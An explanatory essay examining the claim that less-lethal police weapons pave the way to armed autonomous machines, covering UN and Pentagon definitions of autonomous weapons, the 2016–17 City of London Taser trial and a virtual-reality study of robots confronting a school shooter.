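# Less-Lethal Weapons as a Route to Armed Autonomous Machines

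## What less-lethal means, and what the gateway claim says

Less-lethal weapons are meant to stop or disperse people with less risk of death than a gun. They include Tasers, tear gas, pepper spray, rubber bullets, batons and water cannon. Police are the main users. An officer usually holds the weapon, but manufacturers have also mounted some of these weapons on drones and ground robots, and lawmakers have begun to write rules for these armed machines. In 2015 North Dakota allowed police drones to carry Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets (Bourne, 2015, *Police Militarization Takes Off With Weaponized Drones*).

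Critics of less-lethal weapons make the gateway claim, which is that accepting these weapons makes it easier to adopt machines that use greater force with less human control. Defenders answer with the substitution claim, that less-lethal weapons replace more dangerous ones, so fewer people die.

### The weapons and what they do to the body

United Nations (2019) guidance for police classifies a weapon as less-lethal if its expected or reasonably foreseeable use carries a lower risk of death or serious injury than a firearm does. Because the standard is relative to firearms, a weapon can meet it and still occasionally kill people. The standard covers the risk of each use, not how often officers use the weapon. The classification can also depend on the ammunition alone. A shotgun counts as less-lethal when loaded with bean bags but not when loaded with ordinary cartridges.

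Taser is a brand name commonly used for conducted energy devices. A Taser fires two darts connected to the handset by fine wires. Pulses of current then make the muscles contract uncoordinatedly, so the person cannot move voluntarily and officers can handcuff them. On models with an automatic cut-off, the current often stops within five seconds. When pressed directly against the body, the device causes pain without the loss of muscle control. Someone whose muscles have seized cannot break a fall, so a Taser is dangerous to anyone standing at a height. Heart disease, drugs and alcohol raise the risk of serious injury or death, and the spark can ignite flammable vapour, including the solvent in some irritant sprays.

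Pepper spray and the synthetic irritants CS and PAVA act on the eyes, airways and skin. Officers spray them in people's faces from a few metres away, or launch CS at a crowd in grenades and projectiles, which is what "tear gas" usually means. The effects normally pass within about three hours. Treaty law calls such chemicals riot control agents and defines them partly by how soon their effects disappear. But a high dose can destroy tissue in the airways, flood the lungs with fluid and cause internal bleeding. The chemicals can also suffocate people in a closed room or set off a stampede in a stadium.

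Impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets, plastic baton rounds and bean bags, strike with blunt force. Police should aim them at the legs or lower abdomen, because a hit on the head can fracture the skull, blind or kill. The United Nations warns that firing them from any raised position or from the air, as a drone would, makes head injuries more likely.

Official language about these weapons has become more cautious. In its 1990 principles on police use of force, the UN called on states to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons". In 2018 its Human Rights Council used both terms in one sentence, encouraging rules for "non-lethal weapons" while warning that "even less-lethal weapons can result in risk to life". The 2019 guidance avoids "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill. Some other official documents still use the older term, including the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in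 Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive on weapons that work partly or wholly without an operator.

### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

How badly a weapon can hurt someone is a separate question from who decides to use it on that person. The Pentagon directive has the most widely used vocabulary for the second question. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets and using force, not on how advanced the technology is.

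A drone that carries pepper spray over a fight in a car park could be controlled in four ways. Under remote control, a pilot steers it, picks out one man and releases the spray. In a semi-autonomous version, the pilot marks the man on a screen, and software follows him through the crowd and times the release. Under supervised autonomy, the software works out who is attacking whom and sprays the attacker, while an operator watches and can call it off. If the operator can't step in, the drone is autonomous without supervision. Specialists often speak of a human "in the loop" where a person must choose the target, "on the loop" where a person can only interrupt, and "out of the loop" where a person does neither. The Pentagon counts even the supervised drone as an autonomous weapon system, because once switched on it can select a person and apply force with no further human action.

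The same drone can be used with or without a human making the final decision to attack. Anduril, an American arms company, makes attack drones called the Altius 600 and 700 that can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), an operator has made the final decision to attack, because the company and its customers chose to run the system that way. A machine can also be autonomous in one task and not in another, as *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) points out about police machines. A robot that patrols a car park on its own is not an autonomous weapon if a human still has to aim and fire any weapon it carries.

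### The gateway claim in four links

The fullest statement of the gateway claim comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. In 2021 it called for a ban on all armed police robots and drones, whether a person or software controls them and whether the weapon is a gun or tear gas. Its main reason was mission creep, the drift of emergency tools into everyday work. Its examples included the cell-site simulator, a device developed for foreign battlefields that locates phones by imitating a phone mast. American police later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

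The claim is hard to test when stated so broadly. It combines at least four linked claims, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

The less-lethal label makes armed machines easier to adopt. A city council that would refuse a drone with a gun may accept one with pepper spray, because the label suggests that nobody will die. North Dakota's law began as a bill to ban all weapons on police drones, and an amendment left the less-lethal ones legal. In a report quoted in Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014), Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned that officers may also rely on the words "less lethal" and fail to ask whether the force goes beyond what the situation requires. If the label does ease adoption, we would expect lawmakers and buyers to approve less-lethal machines with little testing and to cite the label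 as their reason. Equal scrutiny of both kinds of weapon would be evidence against this, as would public opposition to a Taser drone as strong as opposition to a drone with a gun. Lighter rules alone are weak evidence, since a less dangerous weapon may deserve them. The evidence would be stronger if scrutiny dropped much further than the danger did.

Once police have the weapon, they may add force by using it where they would otherwise have used milder force or none. Ryan Calo, a law professor who studies robotics, said in Truthdig's *Killer Robots Pose Potential Problems for Future Policing* that police already tend to overuse Tasers because they expect the suspect to survive. A robot also adds distance, and Isaacs and colleagues describe how an operator may come to see a figure on a screen instead of a person, and how several officers watching one video feed may each feel less responsible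 for what follows. They also allow that a group deciding in a calm room might show more restraint, and they call for more research. A rise in a police agency's total use of force after it bought the weapon, with no matching fall in shootings, would support this link. So would frequent use on people who merely refuse to move, a case in which the UN guidance advises against both Tasers and irritants. Evidence against the link would be a total that stayed level or fell while the new weapon replaced batons and guns. This is hard to settle from police records, which show what an officer did but seldom what the officer would have done without the weapon.

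Machines, budgets and rules carry over from one payload to the next. Heyns (2017) described autonomous weapons as platforms that can carry any weapon, including less-lethal ones, and the same is true of many remote-controlled machines. A police department that already has a drone with a release mechanism, trained pilots, a supplier and a written policy on force from the air has done much of the preparation for a lethal version. Direct evidence of a link between less-lethal and lethal use would be a department putting a lethal weapon on a machine it had bought for pepper spray, or a policy on lethal robots that reused the text of a less-lethal one. Years of less-lethal use with no move towards deadlier weapons would weaken the link, as would hardware that cannot take another payload. In the best-known American case, police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives attached to a robot.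 The case shows how readily a platform accepts a lethal load, but not that less-lethal weapons lead to lethal ones, because the robot was a bomb-disposal machine and police did not come to use it lethally by first arming it with tear gas or Tasers.

Control may also pass from the operator to software. In The Intercept's *Specter of Drones Firing Tear Gas on Crowds Worries Human Rights Group* (2015), a researcher named Crowley warned that unchecked development of unmanned riot-control devices could lead to the spread of autonomous weapons. Practical pressures also favor autonomy, since some scholars cited by Isaacs and colleagues expect one officer to supervise dozens of robots, which would leave little attention for each decision, and a machine that waits for a pilot's command is useless when its radio connection fails. A mild payload could further lower resistance to autonomy, because a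 mistaken burst of pepper spray is easier to forgive than a mistaken bullet. The link between less-lethal weapons and autonomy would gain support if successive versions of a less-lethal product moved from control by a pilot, to supervision, to control by software, and if the people approving each change cited the mildness of the weapon. It would lose support if operators kept making the decision long after software could take it over. Israel's Harpy drone, which was finding and attacking enemy radars without an operator's help in the early 1990s, shows that autonomy in weapons had other causes, but it doesn't refute the gateway claim, which is about what makes the step easier.

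These links can lead to lethal weapons or to software control, and either could happen without the other. Software could take over a pepper-spray drone that never carries a gun, or a pilot could keep control of an armed drone for good. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accordingly treats force by fully autonomous robots as a separate issue from force by remote control, though it worries about both.

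### The substitution claim

Defenders of less-lethal weapons argue that an officer who carries only a baton and a gun has few choices against a man with a knife. The United Nations holds that such limited equipment may increase the risk to both the officer and the public. *Less-Lethal Technology* (2011), a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, claims that Tasers can reduce injuries to officers and suspects when police use them properly "as an alternative to deadly force".

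Proponents extend the argument to robots. A Taser has a short range, and an officer facing an armed person often cannot get close enough to use it, but a robot can. The robot's operator is in no danger, has less reason to shoot out of fear, and can wait for a negotiator. Isaacs and colleagues present these advantages as the proponents' case and treat them as possible but unproven.

The UN guidance also supports less-lethal weapons where some force is necessary but a firearm would be unlawful. In those situations the weapon may replace a baton or a struggle on the ground rather than a gun, or it may not replace any other kind of force.

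The same weapon can therefore replace shootings in some uses and add force in others. Let *p* be the chance that one use of the less-lethal weapon kills, and *q* the chance that a police shooting kills. Suppose that a share *s* of the uses replaces shootings and that the rest replace nothing dangerous. The weapon then reduces deaths whenever *s* is greater than *p*/*q*. With invented figures of one death per 1,000 uses and 300 deaths per 1,000 shootings, the weapon would save lives if more than one use in 300 replaced a shooting. Nearly all uses could still inflict pain or injury on people who would otherwise have escaped it, so counting all force would favour the critics even when counting only deaths favoured the defenders.

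### A causal gateway and a slippery slope

A slippery-slope argument moves from a modest first step to a bad outcome without showing what connects them. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots with deadly weapons in emergencies. Whitehead responded in *Make Way for the Killer Robots*, "This is how the slippery slope begins." Public protest soon led the city to withdraw the permission, and readers could not have judged from Whitehead's assertion alone whether to expect that.

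A causal version of the gateway claim has to include a mechanism. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, offered one in its discussion of police robots. It said that a commander who risks no officer's life has one less reason to hold back. This explanation can be tested, though some people may also call it a slippery slope. If it is right, police should use force more readily when they act through a machine than when they face comparable danger in person.

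A causal claim also needs a comparison. Suppose a city buys Taser drones and five years later buys armed ones. The first purchase may have led to the second, or cheaper drones and a frightening crime may have led to both. Researchers can test this by comparing cities that bought Taser drones with similar cities that never did. If both groups acquired armed drones equally often, buying Taser drones did not make buying armed ones more likely.

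The more steps a route has, the less likely it is to be completed. Suppose that a route to lethal autonomous machines runs through easier adoption, then a lethal payload, then a handover to software, and that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance of completing the route is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one half. A law that blocks any one step closes that route, which gives critics a reason to prefer narrow limits, such as a ban on lethal payloads, over a ban on everything. EFF replies that taking a technology away from police is far harder than stopping them from buying it.

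### Why AI developers enter the story

A drone that chooses whom to spray has to recognise people in a camera image, judge what they are doing, plan its movements and trigger the device. AI models can do much of this. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that software combining sensor data, selecting targets and deciding when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. An AI developer can therefore supply an armed machine's decision-making software without building a drone.

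Many AI developers set usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with their models. Much like the distinctions above, these policies separate weapons from other work, and decisions kept by people from decisions made by software. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic publicly disputed the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Writing in 2026 about makers of police drones and about armed drones for schools, EFF similarly observed that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on any law.

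## The word "lethal" in rules on autonomous weapons

If governments define autonomous weapons by their power to kill, a robot with a Taser may fall outside rules that would apply to the same robot with a gun. That would support one part of the gateway claim, that a milder name makes an armed machine easier to adopt.

Suppose a robot guards a gate. Its software tracks the people outside, classifies one man as attacking another, and fires a Taser at the attacker. No operator has selected him or approved the shot. The Red Cross, the Pentagon and governments at the UN have each written a definition of autonomous weapons, and whether this robot counts as one depends on which definition is used.

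### The UN talks and the November 2026 decision

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2016 they set up a group of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the word "lethal" has stayed in the group's title. The group's mandate, reprinted in United Nations (2025), required it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". These elements are draft provisions that could become part of a binding treaty or a voluntary code.

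The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. A few days later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Most governments wanted the review conference in November to open treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States favored voluntary norms. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave up one phrase after another on the last night. By half past three in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions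 and restrictions" was gone.

The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, while the Swiss ambassador who presided defended the result as a significant step forward.

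### Whether a Taser counts as lethal

The experts' latest agreed wording is in paragraph 25 of their September report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that can together find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. The system must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life". The previous December's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was broader. Its main sentence did not mention death, and a sub-paragraph kept a system within the definition even if users could also use it only to injure people or damage objects.

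Governments argued about the change on 31 August. South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). China wanted to limit it further, to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, rejected a test based on design because armies often use weapons for purposes they weren't designed for. He gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be very effective against tanks.

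Russia suggested "lethal consequences" as an alternative to "lethal force". In den Bosch objected that nobody knows the consequences until someone has used the weapon. The final wording still refers to a result. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record shortly before the group adopted it that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole sentence, including the manner of engagement, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters.

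On that reading, the robot at the gate seems to qualify. Tasers occasionally kill people, so a machine that fires one is capable of an engagement that results in loss of life. Its makers' intention to spare lives does not matter. Under paragraph 25(b), as In den Bosch read it aloud in August, a system stays within the definition even if people can use it without killing anyone.

A good argument against this reading is that almost any weapon can kill in some circumstances. If a remote chance of death is enough, the phrase excludes very little, and the states that insisted on it presumably meant it to exclude something. Australia understood the proposed "lethal force" to require that the weapon be able to use such force, and 25(b) to cover lethal weapons used with less than lethal force. In den Bosch himself offered a definition from criminal law, under which lethal force is force that a reasonable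 person would think likely to cause death or serious injury. A single Taser shot at a healthy adult on level ground would not normally meet that definition.

The inclusive reading fits the adopted wording better, although the exclusive reading fits the aims of the states that asked for that wording. A government that wanted to field the robot could defend either reading. China's amendment would have settled the question by excluding the robot from the definition.

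The rest of the paragraph is less of an obstacle. The robot's owner may have told it to fire at anyone who attacks a guard, but that order only describes a category of people, and the software still decides who belongs to it. On the chair's reading, such an order does not take the robot out of the definition, although marking one particular man on a screen would. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, adds that the capability test could cover parts of a network that are not themselves weapons. The cameras at the gate and a separate AI model that recognises an assault might then count as components of the weapon system.

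### For and against dropping the word

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons does not require them to be lethal. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A robot that does this to a person meets the definition whether the person lives or dies.

Panama made the main legal argument for leaving lethality out of the definition. The law of armed conflict protects civilians from injury as well as death, and its treaties do not define "lethal force". Panama asked whether an autonomous weapon that severed a civilian's limb would fall outside the definition because the victim survived. Cuba added that weapons that are not lethal can still cause unnecessary suffering, which the law also prohibits. The convention's fourth protocol supports both countries'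 arguments, since it bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which need not kill anyone.

Supporters of the word "lethal" had three main reasons. South Korea and Russia did not want to go beyond the mandate, which is about lethal systems. China did not want rules on highly lethal weapons to cover equipment such as a munition that lights up a battlefield and could, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. The third reason, given by In den Bosch, was that some governments would not accept the paragraph without a reference to lethality.

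Rules can address China's worry about flares without being limited to lethal weapons. The ICRC definition already excludes flares because they light up an area without applying force to a target they have selected. But a definition based on force still covers far more than one based on killing, including machines that only damage equipment, so governments that want narrow rules have reason to resist it.

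France also replied to the critics that weapons excluded from the definition are still subject to the law of armed conflict, which applies to every weapon, with or without an operator. This is correct as far as existing law goes. Leaving out the Taser robot would make little difference if the new instrument merely repeated that law, but it would matter a great deal if the instrument added new limits.

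The ICRC proposed such a limit in August 2026. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk of unlawful attack. A Taser weakens this argument somewhat, because a soldier who is shocked while surrendering will probably live. But the ICRC drafted its ban as a rule on "LAWS", short for lethal autonomous weapons systems, so the ban might not cover the robot at the gate if the definition required a weapon likely to kill.

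### The Pentagon's directive

By contrast, the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons (3000.09, reissued in January 2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target and covers both lethal and non-lethal force. The robot at the gate would be an autonomous weapon system if the US military owned it, whatever its payload.

Such a system normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. The officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Four kinds of system are exempt from this review:

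- semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or non-lethal, that engage only targets an operator has selected;
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that protect crewed bases, vehicles or ships from sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel, which means equipment such as incoming missiles;
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that engage materiel to protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on deployment;
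- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

Only the last exemption depends on how mild the force is, and it covers only force against equipment. The Taser robot does not qualify because it targets a person, and probably also because its darts are physical projectiles. A supervisor who could stop the shot would not change this, since both exemptions for supervised weapons also cover only equipment. So the robot would need the same two approvals as a robot with a rifle.

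If an operator picked out the man, the robot could avoid the review as a semi-autonomous weapon. A robot with a rifle could be exempt for the same reason, so the Taser brings no advantage here either. For force against people, the directive is evidence against the idea that a less-lethal label leads to lighter scrutiny.

The Pentagon's directive offers limited protection. A weapon that goes through review can still be approved, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review requirements for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, a later secretary can rewrite it without Congress. Some of the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers cite it, but it does not bind a city police department that buys the same robot.

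### Why police use falls outside

The UN convention covers wars between states and, since an amendment in 2001, civil wars. The amendment expressly leaves out riots and isolated acts of violence, the situations in which police are most likely to want a less-lethal machine. A robot guarding the gate of an army base in a war zone may therefore fall under the convention, but one guarding a shopping centre in a country at peace does not, however lethal its weapon is.

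In its last days, the experts' draft narrowed from covering all international law to covering only the law of armed conflict, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The change moved the draft further from policing, because police use of force is mainly a question of human rights law, which is stricter than the law of war. A soldier may usually attack an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment, but a police officer may use force only when it is necessary and in proportion to the threat.

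The ICRC nevertheless warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread from armies to police, where their use would probably conflict with human rights law. The gateway claim is different, because critics of less-lethal weapons expect a mild police weapon to prepare the way for a deadly one. Dropping the word "lethal" would do little about either route while the talks cover only armed conflict.

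In peacetime, then, the robot at the gate falls mostly under national law and human rights treaties. In the United States, the relevant law includes a few state laws on armed drones. If the robot carried pepper spray, the Chemical Weapons Convention would also apply, forbidding the spray's use as a method of warfare but allowing it for policing.

### What UN human rights bodies expect of police

To follow the UN guidance on less-lethal weapons, a Taser robot would have to distinguish violence from a refusal to move and detect when a person could fall from a height, when they have flammable spray on them, and when an attack has ended. Officers get these judgments wrong too, but they can be questioned afterwards about what they saw and why they thought force was necessary.

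Heyns was the UN's expert on unlawful killings until 2016. His 2014 report to the General Assembly urged governments to deal with autonomous weapons in war and in policing together, and to include less-lethal weapons, but the talks under the convention have done neither.

Two years later Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN expert on freedom of assembly, published recommendations on the policing of protests. They called for a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Remotely controlled force troubled them less because a person still makes the decision, but they wanted police to use it only with the greatest caution. In an article the same year, Heyns accepted that automation can help an officer who keeps meaningful control, though he thought that officer should then be held to a higher standard. He saw no place in policing for weapons without such control, since police have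 a duty to protect the public, including the person they are using force against.

In its 2020 guidance on peaceful assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, ruled out fully autonomous weapons at protests if they can use lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention. The word "lethal" causes the same difficulty here as in the arms talks, because the rule might not cover a drone that picks out protesters and shocks them. The treaty's general limits on police force would still apply to such a drone. The committee's guidance and the rapporteurs' recommendations are not binding, but courts and governments use them to interpret the treaty, which is binding.

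### Which parts of the gateway claim law can reach

Legal texts are least useful for judging how much force less-lethal weapons add. They can forbid officers from shocking a man who is sitting still, but only police records can show how often officers do it and whether they would otherwise have used their hands or left him alone.

The texts are better evidence on whether the less-lethal label brings lighter rules, and they conflict. The UN draft may exclude a machine because it rarely kills, while the Pentagon would review the same machine as strictly as one with a gun. A gap in the UN draft does not show that governments wanted to permit less-lethal robots. South Korea and Russia based their arguments on the mandate and the need for agreement. China came closest to the reasoning that critics fear, because it wanted to regulate highly lethal weapons and exclude those whose main function is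 not to kill.

A definition can also affect how robots progress from less-lethal to lethal weapons and from human to software control. Under a rule that covers only lethal weapons, a company could develop a robot that selects human targets by itself, sell it with a Taser and improve it for years before the rule applied. Scrutiny would begin only when someone fitted a gun, and by then customers would already trust the software. Under the ICRC's definition or the Pentagon's, the robot counts as an autonomous weapon as soon as software selects the person, whatever it fires. If less-lethal robots do lead to lethal ones, as the gateway claim holds, a check at that point is more useful because it comes before the robot carries a lethal weapon. Neither definition yet provides that check for police robots, because the Pentagon's applies only to the Defense Department and no treaty has adopted the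 ICRC's.

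## Experiments with Tasers and with robots that confront an attacker

Randomized experiments can help show whether police use more force once they have a less-lethal weapon. If researchers randomly choose which police shifts have Tasers, the two sets of shifts should otherwise be alike, so a difference in force probably comes from the Tasers. Criminologists ran such a trial in London in 2016. In 2024, engineers in Pennsylvania tested an autonomous robot that confronts a gunman. This robot was closer to the machines in the gateway claim, but it was unarmed and the test took place in virtual reality.

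### The City of London trial

The City of London Police, who cover the capital's central business district, were the first force in England and Wales to test giving Tasers more widely to frontline officers. Their chiefs let Barak Ariel, a Cambridge criminologist, run the rollout as an experiment. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 frontline shifts between June 2016 and June 2017, and compared those shifts with 400 that had none. Police dealt with 5,981 incidents in that time.

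Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) reported in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* that officers used force more often when Tasers were present. Taser carriers used force 48% more often than officers did under the control conditions. Officers without a Taser who worked alongside the carriers used force 19% more often, and the rate for the whole department was 23% higher. Assaults on officers rose from three to six, while complaints from the public fell from nine to five.

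Hardly any of the extra force in London involved firing the Taser, which officers drew nine times and fired twice. Officers mostly used more of other kinds of force, whereas critics usually worry that they will shock people they would once have talked to. The trial counted everything from handcuffing and restraint to CS spray as force, so the total could rise a good deal without anyone being badly hurt. *What Police Wear and Why It Matters*, a set of lecture slides by Ariel (2019), lists no injuries to suspects.

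The 48% figure, which made the headlines, is the hardest of the three to interpret because the experiment randomized which shifts had Tasers but not which officers carried them. According to Ariel's slides, 84 officers took the training and 58 qualified. Those 58 made up about 40% of the officers on a Taser shift, and they may already have been more willing to use force. The Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, offered another possible explanation in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. It argued that officers with Tasers attend more of the dangerous incidents because they have Tasers.

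The results for officers without Tasers count against the Federation's explanation. If controllers had only sent the violent calls to Taser carriers, the other officers would have had the quieter calls and should have used less force, but they used 19% more. The department's total use of force should have stayed about level, but it rose by 23%.

Another weakness is that the 58 qualified officers seldom worked on control shifts, so the two kinds of shift differed in who was on duty as well as in equipment. Ariel said the Taser was the only difference between the conditions, but the assignment described in the slides makes that doubtful. A cleaner design would have had the same officers work both kinds of shift and leave their Tasers at the station on control days. The slides also describe a trial of 678 shifts over six months, which is smaller than the one the university describes.

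The Federation also objected that the City is a small and unusual place to police, with fewer than 700 officers, and that other departments handle several thousand incidents a day. These differences are a good reason not to expect the same 23% in Manchester, but they don't cast doubt on the rise in force in the City.

### Six assaults against three

The evidence on assaults is much weaker. The researchers argued that the doubling is significant because assaults on officers are rare, but rarity makes a doubling easier to produce by chance. Suppose that Tasers made no difference and that both kinds of shift had equally many incidents. Each of the nine assaults was then equally likely to fall on either kind, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as six to three is

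2 × (84 + 36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 260/512 ≈ 0.51.

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways six, seven, eight or nine of the assaults can fall on Taser shifts, and the doubling includes equally uneven splits the other way. Statisticians call the result a p-value and usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance. Here chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The p-value would have been below 0.05 only if the assaults had split at least eight to one. The 95% confidence interval runs from Tasers cutting assaults by more than half to Tasers multiplying them by twelve.

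The evidence for a fall in complaints is barely stronger. The same calculation for nine complaints against five gives a p-value of 0.42, so defenders of Tasers should not rely on it either.

Ariel's slides nevertheless describe the increase in assaults as significant, and give rates of 0.4 and 0.2 assaults per 1,000 incidents. Those rates are hard to match with the published counts of six and three assaults, which would be roughly two and one per 1,000 if the 5,981 incidents divided about evenly.

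In the blog post *Less than lethal weapons effect*, Benjamin (2020), a psychologist who studies how weapons affect aggression, estimated the effect on assaults at a Cohen's d of 0.176, meaning that the averages for the two conditions differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Benjamin accepted the researchers' finding that the effect was statistically significant but doubted that it mattered in practice, since almost nobody attacked an officer in either condition. Benjamin still praised the trial for studying the question outside the laboratory.

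### The weapons effect and the case for hiding Tasers

Ariel's explanation for the extra force is that some suspects saw the Taser as a threat and became hostile, and the officers responded with more force. City officers wore yellow Tasers on the centre of the chest, according to The Guardian's *Police carrying stun guns ‘more likely to use force and face assault’*. In 1967 the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz ran a laboratory experiment in which people gave electric shocks in the presence of a rifle. Psychologists now use the term "weapons effect" for the idea that the mere sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. Complaints and injuries did not rise, which Ariel took as a sign that the police had not started the escalation.

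The trial is consistent with this account but gives little direct evidence for it. Ariel conceded that the research does not open the "black box" of decision-making. There were only three extra assaults, too few to be the main cause of the extra force. The slides report a 48% rise in force with a p-value below 0.001, which requires at least a few hundred uses of force and an increase of dozens of cases. Suspects may have been hostile without assaulting anyone. But officers who know that a Taser is at hand might also be quicker to grab someone, which would raise the figures even if no suspect noticed the weapon.

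The psychological evidence for the account had also weakened a few months before the London results came out. Ariel pointed out that other researchers had replicated the 1967 experiment 78 times, which is also the number of studies in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) led by Benjamin. Another psychologist, Joseph Hilgard, found an error in the meta-analysis. Benjamin had miscoded some of the variables, according to Retraction Watch's *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018). In the corrected analysis, weapons still seemed to give people more aggressive thoughts and make them see others as more hostile, but Benjamin said that the team could "no longer conclusively" claim an effect on aggressive behaviour, which the London explanation requires.

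Ariel and colleagues proposed concealing the Tasers, which would cost little. Ariel suggested that this might work for police guns too. David Lawes, a City chief superintendent and co-author of the study, said that the department was looking at a new holster or a different position on the body. But the trial compared visible Tasers with no Tasers, so it did not test concealment. Hiding the weapon should help if suspects react to the sight of it, but not if officers behave differently because they know they have it. A new trial could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third set of shifts on which officers carry hidden Tasers.

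Police leaders replied that a visible Taser deters violence. Lucy D'Orsi of the National Police Chiefs' Council told The Guardian that in 85% of cases the presence of the device ends an incident without force. The Police Federation of England and Wales made a narrower claim, that 85% of incidents ended when an officer put the Taser's red aiming dot on the person and did not fire. Both claims cover only incidents in which the Taser was already involved, and neither has a comparison group. Both sides could be right, since an aimed Taser may end a confrontation even if a holstered one makes confrontations more common. The Federation wanted a much larger study, in more typical departments, before anyone hid the weapons.

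The researchers also proposed better training, and later evidence gives this some support. King's College London's *Police use of force* (2024) describes a large trial in which a new training programme made officers 10.9% less likely to use force in a given week, with no rise in harm to officers. The programme dealt with force in general, so it is not known whether training would undo an increase in force caused by Tasers.

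### A robot against a gunman in virtual reality

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) describes an experiment, conducted with Alan Wagner at Pennsylvania State University, in which a robot confronted the attacker, whereas in London people carried the weapon. The 150 participants were students and staff, all men because nearly all school shooters are male. Each wore a headset, held a virtual handgun and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible in a copy of Columbine High School, the site of a real school shooting.

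Two robots, one on each floor, tried to obstruct the gunman. Their software received his position, as if from surveillance cameras, and predicted where he would be five seconds later. An aggressive robot raced to that spot, while a passive one followed him at five metres. Some robots only moved, others also flashed strobe lights and sounded a siren, and a third type added a puff of smoke every second. The researchers left out the passive robot without smoke because people in pilot runs rarely noticed it.

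| Condition (30 men in each) | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive robot only | 32.1 |
| Aggressive robot with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive robot with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive robot with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

Men who faced the aggressive robot with smoke shot 46.6% fewer people than men who faced no robot. Most of the benefit came from the smoke. Adding lights and a siren to the aggressive robot cut the number of victims by 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Adding smoke as well cut the number by a further 35.6%.

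McClurg suggests that the robot worked partly by briefly distracting the gunman. The eye-tracking data give this limited support. The lights and siren made men look at the robot more, but they shot only slightly fewer people. When the robot also released smoke, the men looked at it somewhat less and shot far fewer people. The more likely explanation is that the smoke kept them from seeing whom to shoot.

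The researchers had registered 45 hypotheses in advance. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about two of 45 tests would look significant even if the robots had no effect. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of such false positives by ranking the p-values in a family of *m* related tests and multiplying the smallest by *m*, the next by *m* − 1, and so on. McClurg reports both corrected and uncorrected p-values but describes the work as exploratory and normally judges significance by the uncorrected ones.

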